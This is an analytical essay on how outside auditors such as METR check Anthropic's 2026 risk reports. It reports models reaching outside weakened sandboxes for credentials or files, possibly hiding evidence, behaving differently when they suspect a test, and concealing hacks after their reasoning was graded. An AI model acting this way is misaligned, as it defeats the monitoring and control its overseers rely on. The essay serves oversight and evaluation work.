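Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is 186 pages long. Its section on misalignment (models pursuing goals or using methods that their developers don't want) argues that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm was low. The argument has eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment.

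Each later summary is shorter. In September, the opening summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gave the conclusion in two sentences. The risk was now "low rather than very low", because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made Anthropic less certain.

METR staff read Anthropic's internal version of the August report and published their findings on October 20 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from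 the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Both organizations rated the risk "low", but a reader who compared only the verdicts would miss that their reasons differ. A low risk may stay low as models improve if the reason is that monitoring and training work, whereas the argument that models can't yet do enough damage gets weaker with each more capable model.

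A company has good reasons to withhold details of how its monitoring fails, because attackers could use them and future models might learn them from public text. Details of what the monitoring caught are usually safer to publish. An honest editor who removes only sensitive material can therefore make the monitoring look better than it is. Jurkovic and colleagues supplied the most important part of the missing information in one sentence, by saying which way the withheld examples had changed their view. Developers could do the same in their own reports with almost no effort.

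Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal report. They could notice weak arguments and unflattering examples, but they would have missed a failure that Anthropic had not found or had left out of the report.

### Rounding and outdated verdicts

A separate METR assessment shows how wording can lose information near a threshold. The same risk report covers the danger that AI will speed up AI research so much that people lose control. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report's public and private versions. The public version put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of 2. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, but the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators and suggested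 that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Both versions may be accurate, but a reader of the public one would have little reason to think the factor might already exceed 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

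METR had also objected to the February risk report, concluding in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support its claim of "very low" risk. It later updated the review because it expected Anthropic to change the public report along similar lines (METR, 2026). Wider access does not always lead to criticism. METR (2026) had access to material missing from the public version of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and found that the report generally represented the evidence clearly.

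A verdict can also be wrong because a safeguard wasn't running. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, and that the August report downgraded the company's February verdict. Someone who checked only the reasoning in the February report would probably not have discovered the outage, because finding it required checking whether the classifiers were on.

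Outside commentators have trouble testing such verdicts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk from Mythos 5.2 is low but complains that Anthropic collects a lot of data and then decides largely by feel. On biological risk, he asks what result would have triggered the next threshold. If a developer published that cutoff before testing, readers could at least check the decision against it.

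### What a rate of 3.1% leaves out

Single measurements in a system card raise similar problems. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside its sandbox in 3.1% of test scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5. Anthropic had deliberately weakened the sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach.

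The drop from 39% is too large to be chance in any test of reasonable size, and it is good evidence that the model's behavior in these scenarios changed. The gap between 3.1% and 3.3% is too small to show much. With 1,000 scenarios, each figure would have a standard error of about half a percentage point.

A rate also depends on what testers count. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic test in which agents do routine tasks in weakened sandboxes, where something outside the sandbox would help with the task. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but then behaved in misaligned ways much less often than earlier models did. A recent model would therefore look far worse in a system card that reported how often it reached outside than in one that reported what it did next.

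Severity can vary widely among the cases that count. A rate of 3.1% in 1,000 scenarios is 31 cases. All 31 might involve reading a harmless settings file, or one might involve using an administrator's password and hiding the evidence. METR (2026) used a more informative format in a progress report, which charted incidents by how far the agent knowingly exceeded its limits and how deceptive it was.

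The overall rate of misbehavior also depends on the mix of scenarios. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of mildly tempting scenarios and 22% of strongly tempting ones. If 90% of the scenarios are mild, the overall rate is 3.1%. If half are mild, the rate for the same model is 11.5%. Neither figure predicts how often the model would misbehave in real use, where most tasks offer no temptation and a few may offer a stronger one than any tester thought of.

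The same arithmetic applies to test awareness. If the model suspects a test in 90% of scenarios and misbehaves in 1% of those and 22% of the rest, the overall rate is again 3.1%. In real situations where it doesn't suspect a test, the rate would then be closer to 22%. Nobody has shown that Mythos 5.2 behaves this way, but its system card lacks the estimate cheema asked for, which could help rule this out.

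Anthropic could answer most of these questions by publishing the number of scenarios, the rate for each type, and a short description of every serious case. An outside auditor with the transcripts could also answer them. Test awareness is harder to assess, because someone has to rerun the model with more and less realistic versions of the same scenario.

### What each kind of access adds

Giving auditors wider access has drawbacks. It is most valuable when the evidence they gain has different errors from the scores and flags people already have.

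| Access | Main cost | Confidentiality problem | Dependence on the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw transcripts | Reading time, or computing for AI readers | Customers' details, trade secrets, working attacks | The developer finds and hands over the records |
| The model itself | Hard, realistic tasks and time to run them | Misuse or leaks, especially with safeguards off | The developer chooses the version and the limits |
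| Interviews with staff | Time of busy researchers | Unreleased models and methods | The developer usually decides who is available |
| Internal activations | Specialist tools and skills | Theft of the model, if its weights leave the company | The developer has to host the work or share the weights |
| Employees' reports | Little to file, much to investigate | The reporter's identity | Staff can report without approval but risk their jobs, and the company may hold the proof |

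Transcripts can reveal failures that no grader was checking for. But auditors who read them are more likely to make the same errors as monitors, because both may rely on the model's own account. Auditors therefore need to know how the developer treated that account in training. Anthropic disclosed in August that it had accidentally graded models' written reasoning in a fraction of its training runs. The same kind of mistake led a Google model to mention fewer of its hacks. Auditors could not tell from an individual transcript that the reasoning had been graded.

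A request for transcripts can help even before the auditor reads them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff came across the batch containing the fourth break-in while gathering records for METR.

An auditor with access to the model can choose new scenarios and a different grader, and so need not repeat the developer's blind spots. However, the model may recognize an outsider's test as well as the developer's. Even with access, an auditor may not reach a firm conclusion. Before Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. It solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve, and METR could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR judged that progress was roughly on trend, based partly on a small amount of information from Anthropic. When a system card describes outside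 tests as "consistent" with the developer's view, as the one for Mythos 5.1 does, the results may also be consistent with many other conclusions.

Interviews can bring out information that nobody recorded. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for faster progress. Neither would appear in a benchmark score. But staff can be badly wrong about numbers. In informal polls, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR estimated that models were improving about twice as fast as before. These figures measure different things, and a reader who saw only the poll could easily mistake its figure for the rate of model improvement.

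Evidence from activations should have errors that differ most from those in other evidence, because it doesn't depend on what the model writes. So far the practical benefit is small. In AuditBench, white-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by at least about 3.5 points on models that were better at hiding their behavior. An auditor with limited time would do better to start with varied prompts and use activations only when the model's words and actions seem to conflict.

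The evidence is thinnest for the value of employees' reports. OpenAI's earlier monitor for coding agents caught every case that employees reported. Employees are more likely to know about failures in how people handle evidence, such as reviewers dismissing valid flags or managers overruling a warning. Transcripts and activations don't contain that information, and a company is unlikely to volunteer it.

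These kinds of access can also be combined. According to METR, one of its researchers spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing the company's monitoring. A tester with this access can try attacks the monitor's designers didn't think of, then ask staff what they saw. This measures the monitor's recall on cases Anthropic didn't choose, but only for attacks the tester can think of.

### Who controls the audit

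Wider access doesn't necessarily give the public more evidence. For the October review, Anthropic could veto publication or redact anything, but it did neither. METR then received far more information for its assessment of AI research, including scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews over eleven weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions, state that they depended on redacted evidence, and list what it could and couldn't discuss.

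The public therefore received another short verdict, but it was more useful than a summary of Anthropic's public report could have been, because METR had seen things that report left out. Readers still have to trust METR's judgment, and METR was uncertain. Most of its team thought Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Audits can be published with less redaction. In the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR wrote that redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report said so.

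Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators such as METR continuing access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR also discloses that it works in a building that hosts some employees of AI companies and that some of its staff have strong social ties to such employees, which might require an accountant to decline an audit.

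METR's published reviews weaken one part of this criticism, since an auditor controlled by Anthropic would be unlikely to call the company's report "far from adequate". They don't resolve the point about authority, because METR can't make Anthropic hand over a transcript, delay a release or continue the audit.
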